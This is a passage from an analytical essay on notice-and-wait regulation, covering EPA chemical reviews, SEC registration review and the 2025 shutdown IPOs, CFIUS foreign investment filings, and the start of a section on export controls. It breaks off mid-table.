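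By then companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals, and the agency's reviews had led to action to reduce risk for roughly one in nine. Some of those actions were orders or rules. In many other cases, the company withdrew its notice when it saw that the agency was likely to intervene. The EPA changed what companies did fairly often without winning in court, although every company it negotiated with faced a possible order.

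The low rate of testing is easy to explain if the agency's silence counts as approval. A company that tested its chemical might find a problem and have to give the agency the evidence for an order, while a company that skipped testing could hope the 90 days would pass without one. Companies also had an innocent reason not to do full testing at that stage. About half of the chemicals they submitted never went into production, so testing them all would have wasted a good deal of money.

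### New chemicals when silence means no

In 2016 Congress amended the law so that a company could not begin until the EPA had made a finding, which turned notice-and-wait into something close to a license. The agency must decide that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, or else restrict it as needed. If the EPA misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

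| | 1976 law | After the 2016 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EPA does nothing by the deadline | The company may start | The company keeps waiting and gets its fee back |
| Company objects to an order | EPA has to seek an injunction | The order takes effect; the company may challenge it in court |
| Notices that need a formal finding | About a fifth | All |
| Standard fee for a notice | $2,500 | $16,000 from 2018; $37,000 from 2024 |

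Reviews slowed immediately. By January 2017, about 600 chemicals were awaiting a decision, roughly twice the normal number. The agency cleared that backlog within months but did not get back to the 90-day schedule. From 2017 through 2022, it typically finished fewer than 10 percent of reviews on time. The Government Accountability Office reported that figure in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) and attributed the delays partly to poor workforce planning.

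Staffing is the obvious confounder, because the EPA had to make about five times as many formal findings without a matching increase in staff. With enough toxicologists, the new default might have delayed companies much less. But the default determines who suffers when staff are short. Under the old law, an overworked agency let chemicals through with little scrutiny, and workers or neighbors bore any risk. After 2016, the same shortage held up safe chemicals along with dangerous ones, and the burden fell on the companies.

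Congress also required the EPA to judge a chemical without weighing the cost of restricting it, and to consider reasonably foreseeable uses as well as the one the company intends. Either change would probably lead to more restrictions and longer reviews even if companies could still proceed when the agency didn't respond. The agency also no longer has to go to court when a company objects to an order. Because the reform strengthened the veto and reversed the default on the same day, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

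The number of restrictions is also hard to interpret because the EPA became more willing to issue orders while the statute stayed the same. For a time, the agency cleared some chemicals without an order if it wrote a rule requiring notice of any riskier new use. In March 2021, under a new administration, it stopped relying on that approach.

Filings and withdrawals are also hard to interpret. Chemical makers complain that slow reviews push them to launch new products abroad, which would be a form of deterrence. But the standard fee rose more than sixfold in 2018, which may have discouraged notices for chemicals that a company was unlikely to make. Before 2016, a withdrawal often meant that the company expected a regulatory order, but since then it might equally mean that a customer got tired of waiting.

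The new law did give companies more reason to supply data. Congress still did not require a standard set of tests with each notice, but a gap in the data can now keep a company's product off the market, whereas under the old law the gap was mainly the agency's problem. This encourages companies to test early, provided they believe the agency will read the results promptly. Slow reviews weaken that incentive, because a company that pays for tests may still wait a year for a decision.

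## Securities registration: a 20-day clock that firms agree to stop

The Securities Act of 1933 lets companies go ahead with a public share sale if the reviewer stays silent, a right Congress took away from chemical makers in 2016. But most companies that register shares give up this right by adding a delaying amendment, which stops the 20-day clock on their registration statement. A company making an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, then spends months answering officials who can object to its disclosures but not to the investment itself.

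A notice-and-wait law may give a reviewer more influence than its text suggests, if officials with such a narrow power can still decide when companies sell shares. In the autumn of 2025, a government shutdown sent most of the SEC's staff home for about six weeks, and some companies went ahead with share sales without them.

### How letters replaced the clock

In 1933 the Senate approved a bill that would have let officials decide which companies deserved investors' money. Congress chose a rival bill that required disclosure and left the judgment to investors. According to *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure* (Platt 2024), Congress expected officials to check quickly for obvious faults. The fixed period would let a company and its bankers prepare for a sale on a known date. To delay the sale, officials would have to begin a formal proceeding over a material misstatement or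 omission (one that would matter to an investor).

The Federal Trade Commission, which administered the law for its first year, abandoned that plan with the first batch of filings. Dozens of statements arrived, perhaps more than 100, and about a dozen officials had to read them. They found every statement materially deficient and recommended formal proceedings against all the companies. Their director, Baldwin Bane, instead had them write to each company, list the faults and invite it to correct them.

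The 20 days often ran out before a company could answer, so Bane invited companies to file a trivial amendment, which restarted the clock. Once a company had fixed its statement, officials let it take effect early, which lawyers call acceleration. Congress had considered giving the agency that power and decided against it, but in 1940 it approved what the staff had been doing for seven years. The delaying amendment is now a standard paragraph at the bottom of the cover page.

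James Landis, who helped draft the 1933 act and later chaired the SEC, called the letters an "extra-legal development." Officials could still begin a formal proceeding if a company ignored a letter, but they seldom had to. By 1936 companies had withdrawn statements covering about $300 million of securities, more than three times the amount officials had blocked by formal order. From 1955 to 1971, companies filed 32,312 statements. The SEC issued stop orders against 66, and companies withdrew 546 after receiving a letter.

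Those withdrawals and stop orders add up to less than 2 percent of filings, so the letters rarely ended an offering. But Platt reports that firms received letters on more than 96 percent of the statements that took effect from 1946 to 1951.

### Why companies stop their own clock

The modern process is much the same. SEC staff send comments and usually ask for a reply within 10 business days, according to Mayer Brown (2021). When the company has resolved all the comments, it asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective.

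In a letter urging the SEC to rethink this review, Platt (2026) puts the average delay at four or five months, about twice as long as a company needs to draft the filing. The SEC's first comment letter typically raises 40 to 60 points, and three to five more letters follow. Some reviews are quicker. SpaceX went public in June 2026, 74 days and four rounds of comments after submitting its first draft, according to the newsletter The Dig.

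Davis Polk told clients that in normal times companies rarely remove the delaying amendment and let the clock run, because they fear the SEC will issue a stop order if its review is unfinished. A formal accusation of false disclosure would probably ruin a share sale even if the company were later cleared.

Pricing is a more practical obstacle, and it makes the statutory 20-day clock nearly useless for an IPO. Bankers set an IPO price at the last moment, after collecting orders from investors. SEC Rule 430A lets a company leave the final price out of its registration statement, but as written the rule covers only statements that the staff have "declared" effective. A company relying on the 20-day clock would therefore ordinarily have to name a firm price at the start. If the market moved on day 15, amending the price would restart the clock.

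Companies also worry about lawsuits. Buyers can sue the company, its directors and its underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) if the registration statement is materially false, and Platt cites research in which 10 to 20 percent of companies faced class actions after their IPOs. Finishing the review does not protect them from liability. In its shutdown notice, the SEC (2025) reminded companies that they and others who prepare a filing remain responsible for its accuracy. But finishing the review makes SEC staff less likely to question the filing after the sale. If the staff ask for a correction then and the share price has fallen, the request may prompt a lawsuit.

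Some of the pressure comes from private firms whose cooperation the company needs. Auditors have to consent to the use of their opinion, and a stock exchange has to agree to list the shares. During the 2025 shutdown, Nasdaq would consider a company with open SEC comments only in limited situations, such as when the company had substantially finished the review before the shutdown and clearly accepted the remaining comments. Nasdaq also considered whether the company's lawyers and auditors would state that they believed the comments had been fully addressed. The SEC staff therefore have some influence even over a company willing to risk a stop order, because others in the deal want the staff's questions answered.

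A company also can't avoid the staff's questions by rushing to go public. Once public, it must file quarterly and annual reports, and the staff can raise the same questions when they read those.

### What the comments change

The SEC has released its comment letters and companies' replies since 2004, so researchers can compare what officials asked for with what companies did. Lowry, Michaely and Volkova found in *Information Revealed through the Regulatory Process* that companies added disclosure on the precise topics the staff had raised. An earlier version, *Information Revelation Through Regulatory Process* (2016), counted 3.8 letters per company. It used software to sort the correspondence by topic and a statistical measure to compare how much texts differed.

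The staff's main concern was revenue recognition, or when a company may count a sale as income. A software company that sells a three-year subscription for $300 appears to grow faster if it counts the full amount in the first year instead of $100 a year. Lowry and colleagues found that investors did not discover these problems on their own.

Companies were more likely to withdraw when the staff's letters raised more concern about revenue recognition. At those that still went public, existing owners sold more of their shares, the stock was harder to trade afterward, and later returns were lower. The letters probably did not cause the low returns, since the staff ask more questions when the accounts look doubtful. But the staff seem to have found a real problem that the offering price did not fully reflect. If buyers had fully understood the added disclosure, they would have paid less at the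 start, and later returns should have been normal.

Li and Liu's *The oversight role of regulators* examines offer prices in a sample of 659 IPOs. Of these companies, 473 received letters, an average of seven each, and 186 received none, according to Alpha Architect's *The oversight role of regulators* (2018). The higher average may reflect a different way of counting the correspondence. Companies that received letters lowered their offer price between the first filing and the sale, and those with more correspondence lowered it further. The pattern was stronger among companies with more to gain from hype.

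The SEC has no authority over whether a share price is fair, so if its reviews affected prices, that would be a sign that its influence extends well beyond the text of the filing. The study makes this plausible, especially given its result for hype. The effect is uncertain, though, because a company's weakness could lead to both more questions and a lower price, and a falling market could depress prices while reviews dragged on.

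Other results are less favorable to the staff. Bankers commonly price IPO shares below their first-day trading price, partly because buyers are unsure what they are getting. If staff comments cleared up much of that uncertainty, they should narrow this gap and reduce lawsuits over misleading filings. The research that Platt reviews finds neither effect. The best-supported finding is therefore the most modest one, that companies disclose more about whatever the staff ask about.

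### What companies did when the reviewers left

In September 2025 the American IPO market had its busiest week since 2021. On October 1 the government shut down, and the SEC furloughed about 90 percent of its staff. Companies could still use the 20-day clock if they removed the delaying amendment.

The SEC approved no IPOs during the earlier shutdown of 2018–19, which lasted 35 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s ‘Make IPOs Great Again’ Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block* (2025). Few companies tried the automatic route, and probably none completed it.

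This time the SEC staff removed the pricing obstacle. On October 9 they announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that used the 20-day route and left out the final price, as Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025) explains. A company could set its price as late as 15 business days after the 20 days ended. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, publicly encouraged companies to use this route.

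In *Taking the Plunge*, Cleary Gottlieb lawyers Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee (2025) counted 132 registration statements with the automatic-effectiveness wording between October 1 and November 6, compared with 23 in the earlier shutdown.

| Type of filing | What the company was doing | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | Letting investors resell shares they had usually bought privately | 51 |
| Follow-on offering | Selling more shares when already public | 10 |
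| Traditional IPO | Selling shares to the public for the first time | 30 |
| Direct listing | Putting existing shares on an exchange without a traditional IPO | 2 |
| SPAC IPO | Raising money for a shell company that will look for a business to buy | 20 |
| Other | Equity lines and unusual transactions | 19 |

The two periods were almost the same length, so the increase is large. The pricing relief probably explains a good part of it, but Atkins's encouragement and the strong market before the shutdown may also have contributed.

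The vast majority of comparable filings in those weeks still included the delaying amendment. About 73 percent of the 132 were amendments to statements already on file, and many of those companies may have answered the staff's first comments before October. Most of the traditional IPOs and direct listings had made significant progress in review. The SEC is less likely to review resales and follow-on offerings by public companies, even when it is open. Few of the companies counted, therefore, clearly escaped a long review.

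Navan, which makes software for business travel and expenses, was the best-known company to go ahead. It had filed publicly on September 22 and was about to start presenting the offering to investors when the government shut down, according to IFR's *Navan to seek automatic IPO effectiveness* (2025). Cooley's *How Navan’s IPO Stayed the Course* (2025) describes how the company's law firm planned for the government to reopen during the 20 days and dealt with extra questions from the exchange. Navan raised $923.1 million and began trading on October 30, a couple of weeks late.

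Navan's founders explained their decision to Goswami (2025), in *The CEO who flouted the shutdown to go public*. They said that large corporate customers prefer publicly traded suppliers and that Navan could use its shares to buy other companies. Ariel Cohen, the chief executive, also credited "a really good discussion with the SEC." So Navan talked to the SEC before using the automatic clock, even though the clock allowed it to bypass the agency.

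On October 21, Unilever postponed the spinoff of its Magnum ice cream business, citing the halt in SEC reviews. A spinoff gives shares in the new company to the parent's existing shareholders, so Unilever may have had less need to hurry than a company raising cash.

Cerebras, which makes AI chips, withdrew its IPO filing. Goswami reports that it did so to avoid trouble with the SEC later. But the company had just raised a large sum privately, and its chief executive said the filing needed new facts and figures, according to ION Analytics' *Mixed first trades test shutdown-era IPO confidence*. With that money, Cerebras might have withdrawn even if the SEC had been open.

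### How the shutdown offerings fared

Nobody appears to have published a full study of how these offerings turned out. *Public, Private, Acquired* (Platt and Wansley, 2026) comes closest, with a list of the first seven companies to complete an IPO by the 20-day route. The percentages below are calculated from their prices.

| Company | Price range | Offer price | First-day close | Change | Raised, in millions |
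|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapLight | None listed | $17 | $18.34 | +8% | $296 |
| Navan | $24–26 | $25 | $20 | −20% | $923 |
| Beta Technologies | $27–33 | $34 | $36 | +6% | $1,015 |
| Exzeo | $20–22 | $21 | $21.01 | 0% | $168 |
| Evommune | $15–17 | $16 | $20.23 | +26% | $150 |
| BillionToOne | $49–55 | $60 | $100 | +67% | $273 |
| Grupo Aeromexico | $18–20 | $19 | $20.35 | +7% | $223 |

The pricing relief worked. Beta and BillionToOne both sold shares above their price range, although Goswami wrote that companies could not change their price in response to demand. Investors were evidently willing to buy shares even though the SEC had not declared the registration effective.

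The first-day results are much weaker evidence about the quality of disclosure. Navan had disclosed the slowing growth and continuing losses that worried investors. A hidden accounting problem might take years to appear in a correction or a lawsuit. The list also has no comparison group of similar companies that waited. Its seven companies had well-known banks and law firms, so they are a poor guide to what a less careful company would do.

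The SEC had a backlog of more than 900 registration statements when it reopened, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance Following Government Shutdown* (2025). The staff had already posted similar relief when the agency's funding lapsed again on January 31, 2026. Dunshee (2026) reports that they also made it easier for companies to add shares to an offering that had taken effect automatically. Companies can probably expect the same treatment in future shutdowns, but the ordinary pricing rule still applies when the SEC is open.

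### A near-veto over timing

The staff's control over timing comes close to a veto. Since 1933, companies have had a right to proceed after 20 days, but in ordinary times hardly any use it for an IPO. A delay can do lasting damage, because a company may miss a period when investors are eager to buy. During the shutdown, companies also faced a deadline because their second-quarter results would become too old to use on November 12. One person quoted in IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* expected the backlog to slip to January if the government did not reopen by Halloween.

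Officials could use this control to influence more than disclosure. Platt argues that they have sometimes come close to judging the merits of an offering, and he cites a 2025 statement by Atkins about mandatory arbitration. A mandatory arbitration clause sends shareholders' claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A company can disclose such a clause clearly, so if the staff hold up an offering because of it, they are objecting to the terms of the investment.

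This power comes from advantages other than the 20-day wait. The SEC can block a defective disclosure by its own order, and it wrote the pricing rule that makes its declaration useful. Exchanges also consider whether it has finished its review. An office with a 20-day window and none of those advantages would have much less power over companies. During the shutdown, the SEC gave up the pricing advantage for a few weeks, and a company that had nearly finished its review could raise almost a billion dollars without a declaration.

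Companies' behavior during the shutdown probably understates how many would like to skip the review. Many of those that kept the delaying amendment may have expected the government to reopen soon and so seen little harm in waiting. They also had reason to fear that it would reopen halfway through the 20 days and that new comments would disrupt the sale. That risk would disappear if Congress or the SEC ended the review permanently.

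It probably also overstates how well they would do without it. Most of the companies that went ahead had already been through much of the review, or were ones the staff would have been unlikely to examine. Davis Polk observed in late October that no deal team it knew of would launch with many comments open, which suggests that the companies with the most serious problems did not go ahead.

Some companies seek SEC review for a sale that may never involve the public. A 2012 law lets companies submit a draft confidentially, and some pursue an IPO and a private sale of the whole business at the same time. Platt finds that they use the review as a kind of certificate for potential buyers. Companies now withdraw their IPO filings about twice as often as before the law, so a withdrawal today may mean that the review helped a company find a buyer.

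### The 2026 argument over ending the review

In July 2026 Platt urged the SEC to consider ending staff review of IPO filings, after Atkins asked for bold ideas. He argues that the review made sense in the 1930s, when companies had little expert help with the new law and ordinary people bought most of the shares. Buyers also seldom sued, bringing only 32 cases under the act's main liability section between 1933 and 1951. Companies now have specialist lawyers, large institutions buy most of the shares, and class actions are common. In his view, months of delay mainly encourage startups to sell themselves to larger companies, which can usually close a deal faster.

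He also proposes a milder reform that would let companies choose. The SEC could replace "is declared" with "becomes" in Rule 430A, which would make the shutdown's pricing relief permanent. This would be a better experiment than the shutdown because companies would be choosing while reviewers were at work. The danger is that companies with something to hide would be most eager to opt out. Investors might treat that choice as a warning and pay less, but the findings on revenue recognition suggest that they don't always notice trouble on their own.

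In its reply to the SEC's wider plans for IPOs, the investor-protection group Better Markets (2026) blames the decline in the number of public companies on the growth of private fundraising. It cites research by Ewens, Xiao and Xu in which removing every regulatory cost added since 2000 would not reverse the decline. This is a good answer to the claim that deregulation will bring IPOs back, but a weaker one to Platt, who mainly objects that the comments do not help investors enough to justify the delay. The CFA Institute (2026), which represents investment professionals, would keep strong rules on the main exchanges and create a separate public market for younger companies.

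A group of law professors who call themselves the Shadow SEC defend the letters more directly. They argue that the comments give the market new information, and they are worried about the drop in letters in 2025 (Jenkins 2025, *SEC Review*). The SEC lost 27 of its 299 disclosure reviewers between February and late August. Olga Osvyatsky, whose research the professors cite, is more cautious about the cause of the drop, because outsiders cannot see how many reviews the staff conducted or why they decided not to comment.

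Platt agrees that the staff add value when they review public companies' regular reports, but he doubts that they do so for IPOs, where banks, lawyers and auditors already have strong reasons to find mistakes. The best evidence against him comes from Lowry and colleagues, who found that the staff caught problems in IPO filings that investors had missed. But this evidence supports reviewing the accounts much more than it supports asking the other questions in a letter that may raise 60 points. Platt also proposes a limited review for some filings, perhaps covering only the financial statements, which would keep the part of the process that the evidence best supports.

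## Foreign investment filings: why firms file when they need not

Many foreign buyers of American businesses ask for a government review that the law does not require. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States assessed 140 short filings in 2025, and the companies said only 51 were mandatory, according to the committee's annual report to Congress. The other buyers mostly wanted protection from the President, who can order a foreign owner to sell an American business years after the purchase.

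For its first 13 years, the committee had no such power behind it, so its history allows a rough comparison of the same reviewer with and without that backing.

### A committee that could only study

President Gerald Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States by executive order in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, when many Americans feared that oil exporters would use their cash to buy up American assets. Officials from several departments could study a foreign purchase but not stop it. In its first decade the committee never opposed a purchase, and in 1986 it investigated only one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987).

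In October 1986 the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu announced that it would buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, a struggling California chip company, for about $200 million. Commerce Department officials and part of the Pentagon wanted to stop the sale. Pentagon lawyers spent several days looking for legal authority to block it and found none. Fairchild made 35 to 45 percent of its sales to defense contractors, but it was not the sole supplier to any of them and was not directly involved in any classified projects. The antitrust laws gave no grounds to block the sale either, because the two companies together would not have controlled enough of any chip market.

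Opponents of the deal used the merger waiting period to gain time. They raised a wide range of objections with the Justice Department, which was running the antitrust review. When its deadline arrived in mid-December, the department demanded documents that would take the companies months to assemble. "We did everything we could within the law to delay that process," one opponent told the newspaper, but conceded that there had probably never been an antitrust problem. A Justice Department official denied that the demand was meant to cause delay.

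In February 1987, after nearly four months of argument, the deadlocked committee sent the question to the Cabinet without a recommendation. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, then told reporters that he opposed the sale, and the companies called it off within days. Fairchild's owner, the oil services company Schlumberger, blamed political controversy, which it said made the sale unlikely to close in a reasonable time. Its spokesman said the government had no legal way to oppose the deal. But Washington sources told the Los Angeles Times that agencies could have restricted Fairchild's government work enough to make the purchase unworkable (*Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled*, 1987).

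National Semiconductor, an American competitor, then bought Fairchild for $122 million. Fujitsu's offer had valued the whole company at about $250 million, so the political fight cost the seller roughly half that amount. Antitrust officials cleared the new deal within a month of its announcement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *National Gets OK to Buy Fairchild*.

Officials can evidently stop a deal they have no legal power to forbid, but the committee's review contributed little to the outcome here. Antitrust law caused the delay, the Pentagon had influence as a customer, and a Cabinet secretary made the fight public. This was also just one case in more than a decade. Other buyers may have given up quietly, but there is little sign that the committee changed much on its own before 1988.

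### A President who can forbid

In 1988, Congress gave the President the power to block foreign acquisitions through the Exon-Florio provision (Jackson 2013, *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment*). Officials soon found that they could use this power to influence a deal without blocking it. When the French company Matra wanted to buy three aerospace businesses, the committee opened an investigation to give the Commerce Department time to check how Matra would control exports of sensitive technology. Matra built a new control system in consultation with the department, and the President let the purchase proceed, according to the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Proposed Foreign Acquisition*.

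By June 2018, presidents had blocked only five deals, including a Chinese-owned company's purchase of a wind farm near a military site and Broadcom's bid for the chip designer Qualcomm. *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) noted that other companies may have ended their deals to avoid being blocked.

Before the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review only deals that gave a foreign buyer control of a business. The act extended review to some minority investments and made filing mandatory for certain deals involving critical technology or a foreign government's stake.

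### From a short form to the President

A buyer and seller who decide to file can send either a short declaration or a full notice. Within 30 days of accepting a declaration, the committee can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, begin a review on its own initiative, or reply that it cannot decide from the declaration. In the last case, the deal has no safe harbor unless the buyer and seller file again.

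Companies filing a full notice usually send in a draft first. In 2025 the staff took an average of about five business days to comment on drafts and three more to accept the formal version. The 45-day review starts only after that acceptance. Deals involving critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government normally go on to a second 45-day stage, the investigation. If the committee still has concerns that no conditions would resolve, it can send the case to the President.

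The President must announce the decision publicly, while the committee has to keep even the existence of a filing confidential. This gives a company a good reason to withdraw before the case reaches the White House.

| Filings and outcomes in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations | 140 |
| Declarations that led to clearance | 92 |
| Declarations after which the committee asked for a full notice | 36 |
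| Full notices | 207 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 114 |
| Notices that companies withdrew | 61 |
| Withdrawn notices that companies refiled | 51 |
| Deals that companies abandoned over national security terms or concerns | 7 |
| Deals that companies abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| Notices that ended in a presidential prohibition | 2 |

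The 207 notices cover only about 170 deals, because companies filed 37 of them to replace a notice they had withdrawn earlier in the year. The President prohibited two of these deals, companies abandoned seven because of the committee's concerns, and 15 went ahead with a *mitigation agreement*, a contract in which the companies accept conditions to protect national security. So officials stopped or changed about one deal in seven. Companies refiled another 14 notices in 2026, so the final share may be higher.

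### What the safe harbor is worth

The safe harbor is valuable because the committee's power to call in an uncleared deal never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. For example, the government ordered the Chinese buyer of the dating app Grindr to unwind its purchase, according to *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (2022).

An example with invented numbers shows when filing makes sense. Suppose a buyer expects to gain $10 million from owning a company, and filing costs $1 million in fees and delay. If officials object before the deal closes, the buyer loses only the $10 million gain. If they force a sale afterward, it also loses $40 million, because bidders offer less when they know it has to sell.

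Let r be the chance that officials would object if they examined the deal, and q the chance that they would ever find it if nobody filed. The buyer's expected payoff, in millions of dollars, is 10(1 − r) − 1 if it files and 10 − 50qr if it does not.

| Deal | r | q | Payoff from filing | Payoff from not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 9.95 |
| Somewhat sensitive, well known | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 6 |
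| Very sensitive, well known | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | −10 |
| Very sensitive, obscure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 7.5 |

Filing is better when q, the chance of discovery, is greater than 0.2 + 0.02/r, where r is the chance of an objection. For a deal with a 10 percent chance of an objection, the break-even chance of discovery is 40 percent. A 5 percent chance of discovery each year adds up to that over ten years. In Britain, officials can call in a deal only within five years after it closes. The same yearly risk would then add up to about 23 percent, and the buyer would do better not to file. Much of the incentive to file in the United States therefore comes from the lack of a time limit.

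The last row shows a weakness of any voluntary system. A buyer with a troubling deal that few people know about may do best not to file. Mandatory filing makes most sense for such deals, but officials still have to detect violations. In 2025 the committee issued only two formal findings that companies had failed to make a mandatory filing.

Officials search for unfiled deals using tips, news reports, commercial databases and classified intelligence. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible ones, looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. An ordinary buyer therefore faces a very small chance of a request. The chance must be much higher for a Chinese company buying a well-known American chip maker, but the committee does not publish figures showing how much higher.

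The Treasury is also trying to make filing easier for investors it knows. It has been testing a program that collects information about them before they have a deal to file. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reports that the Treasury expects to open a fast track for frequent filers in 2027.

### How a 90-day limit stretches

A company that hasn't satisfied the committee by the end of the investigation can let the case go to the President, or ask to withdraw its notice and file a new one, which restarts the 45-day review. The committee has to approve the withdrawal, but it often wants more time too. One refiling extends the limit from 90 days to 180, and a second would extend it to 270.

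Withdrawing and refiling a notice is a normal part of the process. In 2025, companies withdrew 58 of the 114 notices under investigation. In most of these cases, officials had told them that the deal posed a national security risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider the committee's terms. Some companies refile because the deal has changed.

A buyer could insist on the deadline, just as a company selling shares could insist on its 20 days, but it would be asking for a quick decision from a President whose officials had concerns about the deal. The deadline gives little protection to a buyer unwilling to risk that decision. Refiling may still be better for the buyer than a strict limit, since officials who ran out of time might recommend a prohibition when another month of talks would have produced an agreement.

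Law firms disagree about why companies withdrew more notices in 2025. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) treats the rise, along with four presidential decisions in two years, as part of a trend toward tougher enforcement. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the increase in withdrawals and refilings at least partly to that autumn's government shutdown. The second explanation fits the longer record better. Companies withdrew 28 percent of notices during investigations in 2025, up from 23 percent in 2024, but the share was about 30 percent in both 2017 and 2022. The presidential decisions are a clearer change, since there were none from 2021 through 2023.

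Mitigation agreements let the committee influence a company long after the review ends. An agreement may bar the foreign owner from certain technology, keep a factory in the United States, or put a government-approved director on the board. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and officials made 40 site visits that year. A company that commits a material breach can lose its safe harbor, which gives it a reason to keep complying.

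### Chinese investors and American startups after 2018

Chinese venture funding of American startups reached a record $3 billion in 2018, partly because investors rushed to finish deals before the new law passed in August. Funding then nearly stopped as investors and founders abandoned deals, according to Reuters interviews with more than 35 people in the industry (*Chinese investors flee Silicon Valley as Trump tightens scrutiny*, Business Standard).

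The economist Fiona Paine estimated how much of the decline came from the law by comparing industries the reform targeted with others, before and after the change. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) summarizes her results. Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer startups in the targeted industries, relative to the others. The number of startups in those industries that received venture funding from any investor fell by about 10 percent.

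The second figure is surprisingly large. Chinese investors took part in only about 10 percent of funding rounds in the targeted industries. If they dropped out of 39 percent of those rounds and every round they left collapsed, the total would fall by only about 4 percent. Much of the remaining decline seems to have come from their American partners. American venture firms that had previously invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in American startups by about 29 percent compared with their investment abroad, perhaps because they had lost partners who shared the risk and could help a startup enter the Chinese market.

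Comparing industries controls for anything that affected all Chinese investment equally. This matters because China was also restricting the flow of money to the United States, as the South China Morning Post's *The party’s over for Chinese venture capitalists in Silicon Valley* describes. But it would not control for political tension over the technologies the law targeted. The rush to close deals before August 2018 could also make the later fall look larger than it was.

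*Selective Scrutiny*, an event study of company data from 2013 to 2023, finds that Chinese companies sharply reduced their purchases of American technology companies after the reform, while companies from allied countries kept buying at the same rate or bought more. If paperwork and delay had been the main deterrent, allied buyers should have pulled back too. It seems more likely that companies responded to the chance of an objection, as they did with merger notices, but worsening relations with China could also explain the difference.

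Some of the lost investment was probably what Congress wanted to stop. Before the reform, American biotechnology startups and Chinese ones working on similar treatments tended to advance together when they shared a Chinese investor. Afterward that link weakened, and the Chinese startups fell further behind. This suggests that investors had been passing on useful knowledge, but it does not show that the knowledge threatened national security. The reform also hurt American companies that had relied on Chinese investors, which became more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to someone else.

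### Money without a board seat

Investors can also respond by keeping their money in a company and giving up some of their rights. The 2018 act covers a minority stake in a sensitive business if it comes with a board seat or observer rights, access to technical information that is not public, or a say in important decisions about the technology. An investor who gives up all of these may be able to invest the same amount without falling under the committee's jurisdiction.

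A foreign investor can also put money into an American venture fund as a limited partner and leave the investing to the fund's managers. Paine and colleagues note that current policy focuses on those managers because they usually get the technical information, and that this focus leaves possible ways around the rules. But a limited partner cannot assume it is outside the committee's reach. The law firm Buchalter (2026) warns fund managers that the identity of their foreign partners matters when the fund invests in technology, infrastructure or sensitive data.

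The law clearly gives investors a reason to give up board seats, observer rights or technical access, and lawyers plan for it, but nobody appears to have counted how many investors did so after 2018. Giving up these rights cannot have been the only response, because Chinese venture firms also funded fewer startups than before.

This kind of avoidance is less worrying than lowering a merger's price to get under a filing threshold, which does nothing to reduce the harm to competition. When an investor gives up access to a startup's laboratory, much of the government's reason for concern goes away. The committee imposes similar limits in some mitigation agreements, which restrict communication between the investor and the company or require approval before the investor can gain more rights. But an investor may formally give up its rights and still learn what it wants from a friendly founder,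 which officials would find hard to detect in a deal that nobody filed.

### Who does the blocking

The committee seems to have a veto in practice. From 2016 through 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices and withdrew 555, while Presidents decided only nine cases. Most of those withdrawals led to new filings, but even in 2025 companies abandoned more than three times as many deals over security concerns as the President prohibited. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* calls the publicly announced cases it studies, from 2008 to 2019, "denials" by the committee. It finds that 92 percent involved Chinese buyers, and that after a denial, foreign takeovers in the target's industry fell and domestic buyers did not make up the difference.

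Companies accept these decisions because of the President's power. A buyer that refuses the committee's terms can expect its case to go to the President, and it has little hope of persuading a court to overturn his findings. Before 1988, companies had much less reason to bargain, and the committee never opposed a deal. The comparison is imperfect because in later decades the government also became far more worried about foreign investment, especially from China, and the committee gained powers of its own. In 2025 it used those powers to impose interim measures in two cases.

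I think the committee makes nearly all the decisions, and firms accept them because the President has the power to prohibit a deal. Buyers who expect to lose usually withdraw before the President has to act, so neither few prohibitions nor many withdrawals can show that a review would work without that power behind it.

Voluntary filing depends on the same power to order a buyer to sell. Without it, the chance of a forced sale in the example above would be zero, and the buyer would be paying $1 million to avoid a risk that didn't exist. Some companies might still file for advice or to keep on good terms with the government, but the safe harbor would give them no reason to.

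## Export controls: licenses, notice-only exceptions and products built to the limit

A foreign buyer can usually skip the filing and risk a forced sale later, but an exporter who ships a controlled chip to China without a license breaks the law, even if officials would have granted one. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also refuse a license on its own authority.

Under this license regime, the government has at times let exporters of computers, encryption and chips give notice and wait instead of applying for a license. The regime also sets numerical limits, such as a key length or a processing speed, and engineers can design a product to fall just under them. A product's specifications therefore give some evidence of what its maker was trying to avoid.

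| | Fast computers, 1998–2001 | Encryption products | Advanced chips, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires notice | At first, computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in 50 countries | More sensitive products, such as network equipment and encryption toolkits | Data center chips just below the main limit, and powerful chips for other uses, bound for China and other embargoed countries |
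| Waiting period | 10 days | 30 days, with pauses | 25 days, with a few pauses |
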